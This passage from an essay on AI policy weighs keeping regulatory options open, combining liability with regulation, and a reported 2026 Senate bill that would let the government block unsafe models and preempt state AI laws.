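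If regulation has to be ready before the most dangerous models arrive, governments cannot wait for proof that they need it. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* for radical efforts to keep regulatory options open if transformative AI is possible at all. Reporting duties and trained inspectors fit that approach well because they are useful whether the risks prove large or small. A detailed standard is harder to justify in advance because companies may spend years complying with a rule that addresses the wrong danger.

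Liability and regulation can operate at the same time. Courts can already hear claims while regulators gather evidence, and Shavell's model gives a reason to use both when neither works perfectly. Congress may also introduce them together. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If it overrode the states' reporting duties without replacing them, the government would lose some of the information it needs to decide when to use its new power to block models.
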